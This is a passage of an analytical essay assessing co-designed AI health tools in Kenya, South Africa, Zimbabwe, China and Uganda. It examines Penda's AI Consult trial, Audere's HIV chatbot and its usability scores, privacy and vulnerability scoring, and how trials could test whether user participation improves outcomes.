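For choosing tests, though, the colour did not predict errors, which the doctors found in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green. There were few red cases, so the tool may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. But the left-in-red rate treated all categories alike, so a clinician who rightly ignored a poor warning about a test would have ranked worse than one who followed it.

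Clinicians reported some warnings that they were right to ignore. One got a red alert for prescribing an injection even after writing that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said the tool marked treatment as incomplete when a patient needed just one immediate dose. Penda could have asked clinicians why they rejected a red alert. It could then have left justified rejections out of the ranking, and the designers could have used the reasons to find where the tool was wrong.

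In an anonymous survey, all the clinicians with AI Consult who replied said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Only 63% replied, though, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to. More of them were "somewhat" satisfied than "very" satisfied, and their comments still mentioned too many alerts and changing recommendations. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who found the baby's heart defect, was more measured. She told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, which sounds like warranted trust.

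Despite this pressure, the clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first but slipped back towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool. The researchers describe the rankings as "positive encouragement", but a clinician near the bottom could well have seen them differently.

AI Consult also gives Penda a new way to supervise its staff. Park reports that the company gets automatic evaluations of clinicians' strengths and weaknesses, and that Sarah Kiptinness, its head of medical services, wants to use them for individual training. A young clinical officer with no senior colleague nearby might welcome that. The same records could affect someone's promotion or contract, although no account of the project suggests that Penda has used them that way. The Norwegian metalworkers bargained over this sort of question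 in the 1970s. Penda's clinicians commented on when an alert should appear, but the published accounts don't mention them having any say in who sees their evaluations or what managers may do with them.

### Where patients came in

Patients had no direct part in the research on version 1. Obong'o and colleagues say they included patients' perspectives through satisfaction scores and feedback from routine care. One staff member thought that AI Consult had raised those scores, and the three-month average rose from about 74% to 77% during the study. But the study had no comparison group, and June's score was the lowest of the eight months even though use of the tool had more than quadrupled since February.

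The published accounts of the two versions do not mention patients in the design work. They credit Penda's clinicians, its quality and IT teams, and the company that supplies its records system. OpenAI says it advised on later development. In the study of version 2, patients contributed their answers to follow-up calls and, if they had signed Penda's general consent form, their records.

Those calls show why measuring patients' satisfaction is a poor substitute for involving them in the design. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that people judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions may therefore disappoint some of the people it protects.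 Parents could have told the designers what kind of explanation would make it easier to go home without a prescription.

Patients might also have had views on the timing of the checks, and Penda could have asked them in the waiting room. Penda moved the checks earlier partly because clinicians were uncomfortable taking back a plan they had just explained. Some patients would surely accept an awkward moment to get the right treatment, but others might lose confidence in a clinician who changed her mind after looking at a screen.

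## Designing with patients: an HIV chatbot for young women in southern Africa

Penda could design AI Consult without patients because they don't operate it. Patients do use a patient chatbot themselves, and they can stop replying if they find it confusing or preachy. One of the better-documented African examples is Self-Care from Anywhere, which the non-profit technology company Audere makes for teenage girls and young women. A user sends WhatsApp messages to an "AI Companion" that answers questions about sex, relationships and health, explains how to use an HIV self-test and can put her in touch with a nurse. Nurses and counsellors see summaries of the conversations in a separate Clinical Portal.

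Women aged 15 to 24 are about 8% of South Africa's population but account for around 40% of new HIV infections, according to allAfrica's *Meet the AI Chatbot That's Talking to Young South Africans*. Most government clinics stock pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), free pills that prevent infection. But many young women don't know about the pills, and some fear that taking them will make people think they already have HIV.

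### What the women changed

*Co-designing trust* (Cooper, Frade and colleagues, 2025) describes the design work in two countries. In South Africa, Audere and its partners held focus groups with young women at a workshop, then gathered feedback in informal conversations at mobile clinics and similar places. The young women's comments led to changes in the companion's tone, navigation and privacy features, including emojis and fake names. In a later focus group, one user recalled that the companion had asked how she was feeling and said "eish", a South African expression of sympathy or dismay, which made her feel she was talking to someone she knew.

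At an earlier stage of design, the team held a two-day workshop in Zimbabwe with sex workers, women who sell sex but don't consider themselves sex workers, clinicians, government officials and "peer microplanners". *Feasibility and acceptability of peer-led assessment of HIV risk* describes peer microplanners as sex workers trained to support other sex workers. The workshop identified a need for local languages and for referrals to services that wouldn't stigmatise the women. These are larger requests than emojis, since avoiding stigma depends on how clinic staff behave. Cooper and colleagues still list regional languages as a next step and report no test of the tool in Zimbabwe.

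Audere built the companion on off-the-shelf language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to aidsmap's *Stepping into the AI-driven future of HIV prevention and care*. Participants could therefore influence how it talked and what it covered, but not the underlying models. Cooper and colleagues call the tool "co-created", but the process they describe is closest to consultation. They don't report how many women attended the workshops, which requests Audere refused or who made the final decisions, perhaps only because their account is a one-page conference abstract.

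### Taking part without being identified

Just attending a workshop can expose someone who belongs to a stigmatised group. A woman who sells sex but has told nobody may stay away from an event for sex workers. If she comes, she may not speak frankly in front of a government official. But officials and clinicians need to hear her complaints, because they can change the referrals and Audere can't. One solution would be to meet the women separately first and let them choose which points to take to the officials, without names.

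In the later usability study in South Africa's Gauteng province, the researchers handled a similar problem well. Some participants practised HIV self-testing with a made-up result, which could have upset women living with HIV. The researchers therefore placed those women in the group that only chatted with the companion, along with many HIV-negative women so that being in the group didn't reveal anyone's status.

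Young women who want privacy won't necessarily ask for a chatbot. In Ghana, *Co-developing a women-centered HIV prevention intervention* sets out a trial of a closed WhatsApp group, based on a framework that researchers developed with young women. Trained facilitators moderate the group, and members can also message them privately. The group offers peer support, which a chatbot can't, but other members can see who has joined. Audere is an AI company, so the women it consulted were unlikely to end up with a moderated group, even if some would have preferred one.

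### How the usability score works

In *Self-Care from Anywhere*, Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues (2026) tested the companion with 97 young women between November 2024 and May 2025. Each woman used it while a researcher watched, and 41 also did the simulated self-test. The women then rated the companion on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

The scale has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five favourable statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", alternate with five unfavourable ones, such as that the system was unnecessarily complex. The researcher subtracts 1 from the rating of each favourable statement and subtracts the rating of each unfavourable one from 5. Each statement then scores 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives the final score.

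Suppose a woman rates the favourable statements 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. She earns 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 18 points. She rates the unfavourable ones 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and earns 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 points. Her total is 35 points, which is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 87.5.

That is almost exactly the Gauteng average of 87.7. A score of 68 is about average for all kinds of systems, and Bokolo and colleagues class anything above 80 as excellent. The scores are not percentages of satisfied users or completed tasks. The questionnaire mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, so someone who carelessly answers 5 to everything scores only 50. But a participant who wants to please the researchers can easily see which answers are flattering. None of the ten statements is about whether the advice was correct.

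Cooper and colleagues report a score of 88.1 from 90 young women. This seems to be part of the result that Bokolo and colleagues report, because they give the same average for their 90 participants aged 18 to 24.

The differences between groups are more useful to a designer than the average. The 24 participants who hadn't finished school gave the companion 80.6, compared with 90.1 among those who had. The 11 women living with HIV gave it 79.3, compared with 88.8 among HIV-negative women. The second gap could be due to chance because the group is so small, but a lower score makes sense for a tool that mostly discussed prevention. Audere has since added material for people living with HIV on staying on treatment, mental health and social support. This is the clearest case in the published accounts of a test result changing what the tool offers.

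### Intentions and workloads

Before and after using the companion, the women also answered six questions about how likely they were to seek HIV care. Average scores rose slightly on five questions but not on the sixth, about seeking treatment after a positive test. None of the changes was statistically significant. Bokolo and colleagues still write in their discussion that using the toolkit "was associated with an increase" in intentions, but their results don't support this.

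The study could have missed a small effect. It compared the group's averages before and after. Because the same women answered both times, analysing each woman's own change would have been more sensitive. Many of the women were also probably in touch with HIV services already, so their intentions may have had little room to strengthen. This kind of study also can't show whether a change in intentions would improve anyone's health.

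The 44 health workers who tried the Clinical Portal were mostly HIV testing counsellors and nurses. They watched two short videos and then managed simulated cases. Most rated the portal positively, but 23%, or about ten people, had concerns about workflow and managing more clients. Bokolo and colleagues suggest that the portal may save time once staff know how to use it. Practice would probably help with the menus, which some found confusing. But if the chatbot finds more young women who need a nurse, those nurses will have more work even once they know the portal well.

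The portal also revealed a conflict between the two groups of users. Young women liked being able to use a made-up name. One health worker asked what would happen if a client returned under a different name, because she could then have two records, each with only part of her history. Bokolo and colleagues call this tension "critical" and leave it for future research. It would be a good test of the users' influence, since Audere can't fully satisfy both groups, and the health services that adopt the tool are much better placed than the young women to press their case.

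### Who the Gauteng study could not represent

Participants had to read and understand English, and three-quarters had finished school. The researchers recruited them through Shout-It-Now, a South African organisation that provides HIV and sexual health services to young people and runs the chatbot with Audere. The sample therefore favoured urban women who already used such services. Only seven participants were 16 or 17, and each needed a parent's consent. Girls who can't let their parents know they are having sex might value a private chatbot most, but they are unlikely to ask for that consent.

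The mock test results were ethically sensible, but they limit what the study can show. A woman who gets a pretend positive result can judge whether the instructions are clear, but she can't know how she would react to a real one, alone in her room. One participant worried that someone might take her own life after testing, and said that a doctor could provide proper counselling.

Three of the Gauteng paper's ten authors, Sasha Frade, Shawna Cooper and Sarah Morris, work for Audere, the company whose product they studied. They also co-wrote *Acceptability, Usability, and Clinical Appropriateness of an AI-Powered Tool* (Mahlalela, Maboa and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a related Audere tool. Involving developers helps because they know the software and can fix problems the tests reveal. The Gauteng paper also includes unflattering findings, such as the health workers' doubts. But Audere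 has an interest in a high score, so someone outside the project should repeat the test.

### Why young women confided in a chatbot

Users mostly praised the companion by comparing it with people. One said some nurses had an attitude and would start treating her badly while she was still explaining her problem. Another said a friend would ask how she could have done such a thing, whereas the AI would just give her advice and options. Unathi, a 24-year-old user who spoke to allAfrica under a pseudonym, said when she talks to nurses about sex, "You get judgement and weird looks". The companion also didn't ask for an identity number, and it let users delete their conversations.

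An earlier HIV chatbot got a similar reception. *Technology-Assisted Interventions in the Delivery of HIV Prevention, Care, and Treatment Services* reviews a study in which 79.2% of users rated the experience better than talking to a human counsellor. That rating partly reflects the counselling they were used to. A clinic could also deal with rude nurses, which would help women who don't have a phone.

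Feeling comfortable with the companion didn't always mean trusting it. According to the quotation labels, one Gauteng participant said she had felt "so comfortable" using it but also said "I do not trust AI", because it has no real feelings. Her caution seems reasonable, since she could use it for information and still want a person in a crisis.

### When the trust is misplaced

An earlier Audere prototype shows that a chatbot can score well on usability and still give inaccurate answers. Govathson, Chetty-Makkan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking barriers*, had 130 adults each try the prototype, called "Your Choice", for 15 minutes in 2023 or 2024. Its two versions scored 93 and 97 for usability, higher than the later companion, but the transcripts contain serious mistakes. The chatbot told a breastfeeding woman that PrEP was not recommended for her, although current guidance allows it.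 It told another user that a person living with HIV can still take PrEP, which is not adequate treatment and can lead to drug resistance. When asked whether people with blood type O are immune to HIV, it replied that the evidence wasn't completely conclusive.

These answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant, which are long out of date, and the prototype had no medical database. Audere has since added one, along with a slang dictionary. One woman in Gauteng had thought that a pregnant woman with HIV should take PrEP to protect the baby, and learned from the new companion that the mother needs HIV treatment instead. The prototype had misled a user on almost the same question, yet both versions got excellent usability scores.

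Audere's own figures on accuracy are incomplete. Morris, Maricich and colleagues (2025), in *Building a safe, accurate AI companion*, say that safeguards "effectively limited" inaccurate answers, but that data on how often the chatbot made things up were still being analysed. Coakley, Maakamedi and colleagues (2026), in *High acceptability, nuanced realities*, surveyed 961 young women who used two South African sexual health chatbots, and 86.8% trusted the information. Their summary doesn't report how often the information was right, so we can't tell whether that trust was warranted.

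Users may also misjudge who can read what they write. The portal gives health workers summaries of chats, and Managed Healthcare Executive's *Meet Aimee, the Artificial Intelligence Ally Taking On South Africa's HIV Crisis* says local health workers monitor conversations. (Audere and Shout-It-Now released Aimee, a version of the chatbot, in 2025.) Audere also pays trained young people to review conversations, with identifying details removed, and correct the chatbot's replies. This gives young people a continuing role in the design, but it also means more people read the conversations.

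A nurse quoted in Think Global Health's *How AI Besties in South Africa Are Changing Uptake of HIV Medication* said that clients were uncomfortable telling nurses certain things and "said different things to Aimee", which helped her prepare for their visits. This is useful if the client knows that the nurse will see a summary, but otherwise the chatbot reveals what she wanted to keep from the nurse. One user of the 2023 prototype reported a negative HIV test and added "please don't share my status", although the chatbot was meant to summarise such answers for a health worker. Bokolo and colleagues don't report asking the young women how they felt about the summaries. Coakley and colleagues did hear concerns about personal data from the 27 peer providers in their focus groups, especially in rural and peri-urban areas.

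Trust in Aimee matters most outside working hours, when no nurse is available. In *Community Voices at the Centre*, Tata (2026), who works for Shout-It-Now, reports that nearly 30% of messages to the chatbot arrived during those hours, and that young women were more likely to write about crises and emotional problems then. One user told Aimee in their third conversation that she was thinking about ending her life. A test in which each participant uses the chatbot only once could easily miss such a disclosure.

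Aimee is advertised as "your personal AI bestie", which may encourage users to expect a friend's help in an emergency. The software can flag a risk of self-harm so that a health worker can follow up by phone. Morris and colleagues say the safety triggers worked but give no figures, and the published accounts don't say how long a user waits for a call at night. Morris and colleagues also say the chatbot could have handled many users' requests for a human. It may have been able to answer their questions, but some of those users may have wanted to talk to a person. Unathi said the option of talking to a health worker made her trust the platform more.

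### The vulnerability score

The portal also shows health workers a "predictive HIV vulnerability score" for each client, which is meant to help them decide whom to contact first. The software looks for signs of risk in the conversation, which in the 2023 prototype included sex without condoms, several partners, paid sex and sex after drinking. Audere took its criteria from South Africa's PrEP guidelines and HIV policies, and from informal interviews with people involved in providing PrEP.

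The score is the part of the tool that most directly judges users, but none of the published accounts describes young women helping to choose what counts towards it or how much. Nor do they describe users seeing or correcting their scores. The health workers in Gauteng could see the scores, though some had trouble finding them because they appeared only when the mouse hovered over the right spot.

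The software could misjudge a user's risk. Unathi has asked the chatbot how to help a friend with mental health problems. If a user asked about a friend's unprotected sex, the software might attribute the risk to the user. It could also in effect class a Zimbabwean woman as a sex worker when she doesn't call herself one. When a peer microplanner assesses a woman's risk in person, the woman at least knows it is happening and can object.

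There are good reasons not to give users full control of the score. Young women often underestimate their risk, and a user who lowered her own score might miss a call that would have helped her. Epidemiologists are also better placed to judge how much having several partners raises the risk of HIV. But users could reasonably help decide what the score is called, who sees it and what happens after a high score. The companion could also show a user the facts it had recorded and ask whether they were about her. Audere could test this fairly cheaply by having young women check the facts behind their own scores and counting the errors.

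### Other chatbots for patients

Two other chatbots rely on users' help in different ways. allAfrica's *AI Midwife Seeks to Fill Gaps in Zimbabwe's Maternal Health Care* (2026) describes DawaMom, a pregnancy chatbot from the Zambian start-up DawaHealth. Girl Effect's *INUA Health* describes a sexual and mental health companion for young people. Like the HIV chatbot, both run on WhatsApp.

| Tool | Who shaped it | Languages | Documented use |
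|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Care from Anywhere | Young women in South Africa; women who sell sex, clinicians and officials in Zimbabwe; paid young reviewers | English with local slang; Zulu planned in 2025 | 9,310 young people signed up to Aimee from March to November 2025 |
| DawaMom | More than 25 health workers; more than 30 women who helped build a language dataset | English, Shona, Ndebele and Tonga | More than 20,000 users by October 2026, according to the company |
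| INUA Health | Girls, their partners and health experts, according to its maker | Girl Effect's companions understand Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English | No separate figure; 35 million messages across all its chat services in more than ten years |

Sign-ups and message counts show how many people used a chatbot, but not whether it helped them. Only Aimee also has figures on how many users took up care. Tata reports that 49% of the 4,643 people who engaged with the AI companion took up some kind of care, most often an HIV test. The share was 35% among everyone who used any main function, and allAfrica reports about a quarter of all users. All three percentages represent roughly the same 2,280 people, divided by different totals. Some of them would have taken a test anyway, since a service that offers HIV tests had introduced many of them to the chatbot.

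DawaMom gave health workers the main say over content. They translated and checked the material, and the chatbot answers only from a database of it, which should make invented advice less likely. Women helped shape how the chatbot speaks by helping to build a dataset of the mix of English and Shona that people use. That solves a problem Audere avoided by testing only in English. But the article doesn't mention pregnant women choosing the topics or deciding which services should be free. DawaHealth charges a subscription for personalised monitoring and home visits, and a poor woman with a risky pregnancy might have wanted those to be free first.

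Girl Effect went further and trained its own language models on young people's messages, according to its *AI and ML*. Users therefore influenced the models themselves, which participants in co-design projects rarely do. But they had written to ask about growing up, and Girl Effect doesn't say whether it asked their permission before training on their questions.

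## Testing whether participation made a difference

When developers report that a co-designed tool worked, they may mean that people liked it, people used it, clinicians made better decisions with it, or patients became healthier. Each of these can be true without the next. An early HIV chatbot got excellent usability scores while giving wrong advice about PrEP, and Penda's clinicians approved nearly every AI Consult reply they rated but often changed nothing afterwards.

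A fifth claim is that participation caused any of these results. A tool may succeed because its model is good, managers coached the staff, or the clinic was already well run. To show that participation helped, researchers would have to compare the tool with one built without participation.

### The AI Consult trial

The best evidence on patients' health comes from a trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran in 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the automatic version of AI Consult and 51 to use the same records system with the tool switched off. Patients were in the same group as their clinician and didn't know which group that was. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347, leaving out those they couldn't reach and those who had seen more than one clinician.

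The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event.

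The table gives the main results as odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The odds ratio is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely with the tool. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
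|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for the diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
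| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| High patient satisfaction | | | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult made patients healthier or harmed them. Independent reviewers found no death or hospital admission caused by the tool, but there were so few serious events that the trial could easily have missed a rare danger.

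### Why the totals and the odds ratio disagree

Patients in the AI Consult group had eight more treatment failures than the other patients, and their raw odds of failure were about 8% higher. After the researchers adjusted for clinics and clinicians, the AI Consult group's odds were 23% lower than the other patients' odds.

The most likely reason is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the others. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker, the AI Consult group would have had more failures even if the tool helped.

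Suppose that without the tool, treatment fails for 5% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and that the tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 4% and 0.8%. Suppose also that 1,000 patients with the tool attend the first clinic and 500 attend the second, while 500 patients without it attend the first and 1,000 attend the second. Treatment then fails for 44 patients with the tool (40 + 4) and 35 without it (25 + 10). The totals make the tool look harmful even though it reduced the failure rate at both clinics.

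Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or report the number of failures at each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with it but is weaker evidence than it appears, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. A clinic with few failures would have an estimate near that average almost regardless of what happened there.

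The adjusted figure is still the better guide because it accounts for where patients were treated, but a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the model. The uncertainty is greater because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. That is only 1% of everyone enrolled, but failures were so rare that a few dozen missing patients could affect the result.

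NPR described the result as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant because such cases were rare. Most readers would think that fewer patients in the AI Consult group had failures, but more did. NPR also assumes that the decrease was real and the trial was just too small to confirm it. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the tool may have helped a lot, done nothing or done slight harm. Even if the central estimate is right, the tool would prevent only about five failures per 1,000 patients.

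### Better decisions, at least in the notes

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The physicians rated how far they agreed that the diagnosis and the treatment plan were appropriate, on a five-point scale. Clinicians with AI Consult did better on both. Their odds of getting a higher rating for diagnosis were 74% greater (an odds ratio of 1.74), which doesn't mean that they made 74% more correct diagnoses.

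This is good evidence of better notes but weaker evidence of better care. The software let clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into the patient's record, so some of the better notes may contain the model's reasoning even where the clinician did nothing differently. In analyses of particular conditions, the researchers found no clear improvement in how clinicians used antibiotics or malaria drugs, diagnosed high blood pressure or dealt with malnutrition in children, though some of these analyses had too few cases to reveal a modest change.

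The one change in prescribing was lower spending on antibiotics, by about $0.15 per patient with the tool after adjustment, while the language model cost $0.04 per patient. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs, since they prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as often in both groups. The researchers did this analysis after the trial and left out the other costs of running the tool, so it doesn't establish that AI Consult saves money.

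A stricter test of decisions would use evidence other than the clinician's own notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless, Ravi and colleagues compared health workers' care plans made with and without a language model's help. Physicians who had seen the same patients rated the plans without knowing which were which. The researchers also checked decisions about malaria, urinary infections and anaemia against laboratory results, which don't depend on how well a note is written.

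### What clinicians did with red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the panel to review 1,000 red alerts, AI Consult's most serious warnings. The physicians judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424. They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it entirely in 232. The panel considered their response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Even if all 195 cases of following the advice fully were unjustified, the panel still judged that clinicians set aside some or all of the advice without good reason in at least 521 cases, and the tool can't help much in such cases, however good its advice is.

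The panel may have been too harsh. The physicians were reading a record without other patients waiting, and a clinician may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it. Penda would have to ask the clinicians whether this was the case.

Patients in both groups were about equally satisfied. Among the 826 who answered a survey on the day of their visit, the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% thought the consultation was the right length. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Patients never saw the tool, so their satisfaction shows only that it didn't make the visit worse for them. They also answered before they could know whether the treatment had worked.

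Better reasoning may only slightly improve health outcomes in primary care because many conditions clear up by themselves, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham. The figures from Penda fit this explanation. In the earlier study of the same tool, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of the patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

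### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few treatments of any kind halve the failure rate in general primary care, so this was an ambitious target for software that gives advice. Suppose the true effect is a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, or two fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

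n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 0.020 and 0.018:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) ÷ 0.000004 ≈ 73,000

That requires 73,000 patients in each group, compared with about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The difference between the rates is one-fifth as large, and the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference, so the trial has to be more than 25 times larger.

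Patients who see the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinical officer provide less information than 90 patients who each saw a different officer. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5, known as the design effect. Doing the same here gives about 110,000 patients per group, or 220,000 in total. At the pace of the actual trial, enrolling them would take more than five years.

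Even that would not be enough with the same staff, because the design effect grows as each officer sees more patients. On the researchers' assumptions, 51 officers could never provide more information than about 9,000 unrelated patients, however many patients they saw. With 90 patients per officer, a trial would need more than 1,200 officers in each group. Penda's trial had 103 in total.

Other estimates are similar. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the trial's sponsor, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Two academics hired by PATH calculated that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect changes in serious events such as deaths. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

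### What the trial randomised

A trial with 220,000 patients could determine whether AI Consult reduces treatment failures, but not whether involving clinicians in its design helped. One group had the tool and the other did not, and nobody used a version built without clinicians' comments, so any benefit might have come from the language model alone. The disappointing main result is also not evidence against participation, because the tool might have done worse without clinicians' input.

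Agweyu and colleagues use "codesigned" for two different things. The company that supplies Penda's records system codesigned the automatic checks and the screen with Penda, and Kenyan researchers and clinicians codesigned the study. Both kinds of collaboration are worthwhile, but we can't tell from either how much say the clinical officers using the tool had.

Comparing the two versions of AI Consult wouldn't show whether participation made a difference either, because Penda also made many changes that clinicians hadn't asked for. Some of the officers who worked without the tool in the trial had probably used it in the earlier study. If they had learned from its warnings, the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

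### A co-designed chatbot in China

A trial from China appears at first to be the missing test of whether co-design makes a difference. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a chatbot that asks people about their health and suggests possible diagnoses, tests and preventive steps. Twelve patients, eight caregivers and 16 health workers from Beijing helped design it. In role-play sessions, community members acted as designers and criticised the prototypes, while researchers played patients who had trouble reading.

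The trial took place in 11 provinces in March 2025 and included 2,113 people, 59% of them in rural areas. Everyone consulted the same chatbot, but half first received short lessons on using it, including how to start a conversation, while the others spent the preparation time recalling their symptoms. Assessors read the conversations and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

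Both groups therefore had the co-designed chatbot, and the trial tested the lessons. Community members had helped design the lessons too, but no group received lessons that teachers had written without their help. The trial supports teaching people to use a chatbot, but it can't show that co-design improved the lessons or the chatbot. Yet Li and colleagues conclude that "codesign offers a scalable solution", and the team's blog post, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, credits "our co-designed system" with the improvement.

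The scoring also favoured the lessons somewhat, because the assessors had used similar scores to refine the chatbot and the lessons before the trial. They didn't know which participants had received the lessons. When participants rated their own understanding, the two groups hardly differed (3.79 and 3.72). Nobody measured whether participants' health improved.

Li and colleagues had no usual-care group because doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. Instead, they collected 110 conversations from clinics and 110 from an online doctor service, and P&P Care scored higher than both. But those patients had not been randomly assigned, and the assessors could easily tell which conversations involved a human. In 39% of the clinic visits, the clinician also examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest, and a score based on conversation can't fully capture that examination.

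In the first design sessions, the community members had tried three existing Chinese health chatbots and found them hard to use. The researchers could have made a more useful comparison by randomly assigning people to one of these or to P&P Care. This would have tested the co-designed chatbot against an existing one, though a difference might still have come from the underlying model.

The design work gives some clues about what participation added. In a pilot in mountainous areas, people completed only four of ten consultations because the internet connection kept failing, so the team made the chatbot work on weaker networks. The blog post calls this a "community-identified barrier", but the team could have found it in a log of dropped connections, without a workshop. An older woman's worry about how to start a conversation is a better example of what participation added, because a log would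 have shown only that she typed nothing. But an ordinary interview might also have uncovered her worry, without giving her any share in the decisions.

### Agreement with health workers in Uganda

Some developers judge a tool by how often it agrees with local health workers. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a pilot in four districts of an AI system for tracking illnesses that cause fever. The pilot found high agreement between the system and Village Health Teams, Uganda's community health workers.

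Checking whether software agrees with experienced health workers is a sensible early test, because software that calls a case routine whenever they are alarmed shouldn't be deployed. But high agreement doesn't show that either the software or the health workers are right. Suppose health workers judge 900 of 1,000 fever cases correctly. Software that copies all their judgements, including the 100 mistakes, agrees with them every time and improves nothing. If the only possible answers are yes and no, software that is always right agrees with them only 90% of the time, so it scores lower than the software that copies them.

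Health workers' records contain mistakes. *Characteristics of healthcare workers and health facilities associated with inaccurate recording* compared malaria test results recorded by health facility staff with an expert panel's reading of the same tests. In Uganda, the two matched for 90.9% of 37,137 tests. Most of the errors were results wrongly recorded as positive. Of the tests the panel read as negative or invalid, staff recorded 2,698, about one in six, as positive. Software trained to agree with such records would learn to report malaria too often, though Village Health Teams may be more or less accurate than these facility staff.

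Agreement can also be high because nearly all cases are alike. If 98% of fevers are routine, software that labels every fever as routine will agree with a careful health worker about 98% of the time but miss every outbreak.

A surveillance system would be useful if it helped officials learn of outbreaks sooner and respond to them. To test this, researchers could introduce the system in some districts before others, in random order, and count the days between the first laboratory-confirmed case and the official response. They could then check whether fewer people fell ill. If Village Health Teams had helped design the system, a good result would not show whether their help was the reason.

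### A trial of participation itself

To test whether participation makes a difference, researchers would have to randomise how teams design a tool. Suppose a health ministry wants software that helps nurses treat high blood pressure. It recruits 20 small design teams and gives them all the same language model, medical guidelines, safety checks and deadline. Ten teams, chosen at random, interview nurses and patients and test prototypes with them, but make every decision themselves. The other ten give nurses and patients a binding vote on certain decisions, such as which warnings may interrupt a visit. Each tool then goes to several randomly chosen clinics that had no part in designing it, while other clinics continue without one.

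The ordinary teams should still consult users, because hardly anyone recommends designing a clinical tool without talking to clinicians. If they consulted nobody, the trial could show only that some contact with users is better than none. The ministry would also have to decide whether to give the participatory teams extra money to pay for people's time. If it did, the trial would show whether participation helps at all. If all the teams had the same total budget, the trial would show whether participation is worth its cost, since the participatory teams would have to pay for people's time out of that budget.

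Using 20 teams rather than two helps separate the effect of the votes from differences between teams, such as one having a gifted designer. If two teams built one tool each, even a trial with a million patients could show only which tool was better, not whether the votes were the reason.

Blood pressure is a practical outcome because treatment often fails to control it. If 60% of patients still had high blood pressure after six months with the ordinary tools, detecting a fall to 50% would take about 390 patients per group by the formula above, compared with 73,000 for the rare failures at Penda. The trial would need more than that because patients of the same clinic tend to be similar, as do tools from the same team. Researchers could also record whether nurses liked the tool, how they responded to its advice, and whether a physician who examined the same patients agreed with their decisions.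 If the participatory tools were more popular but blood pressure control was the same in both groups, these measures would help show where the benefit was lost.

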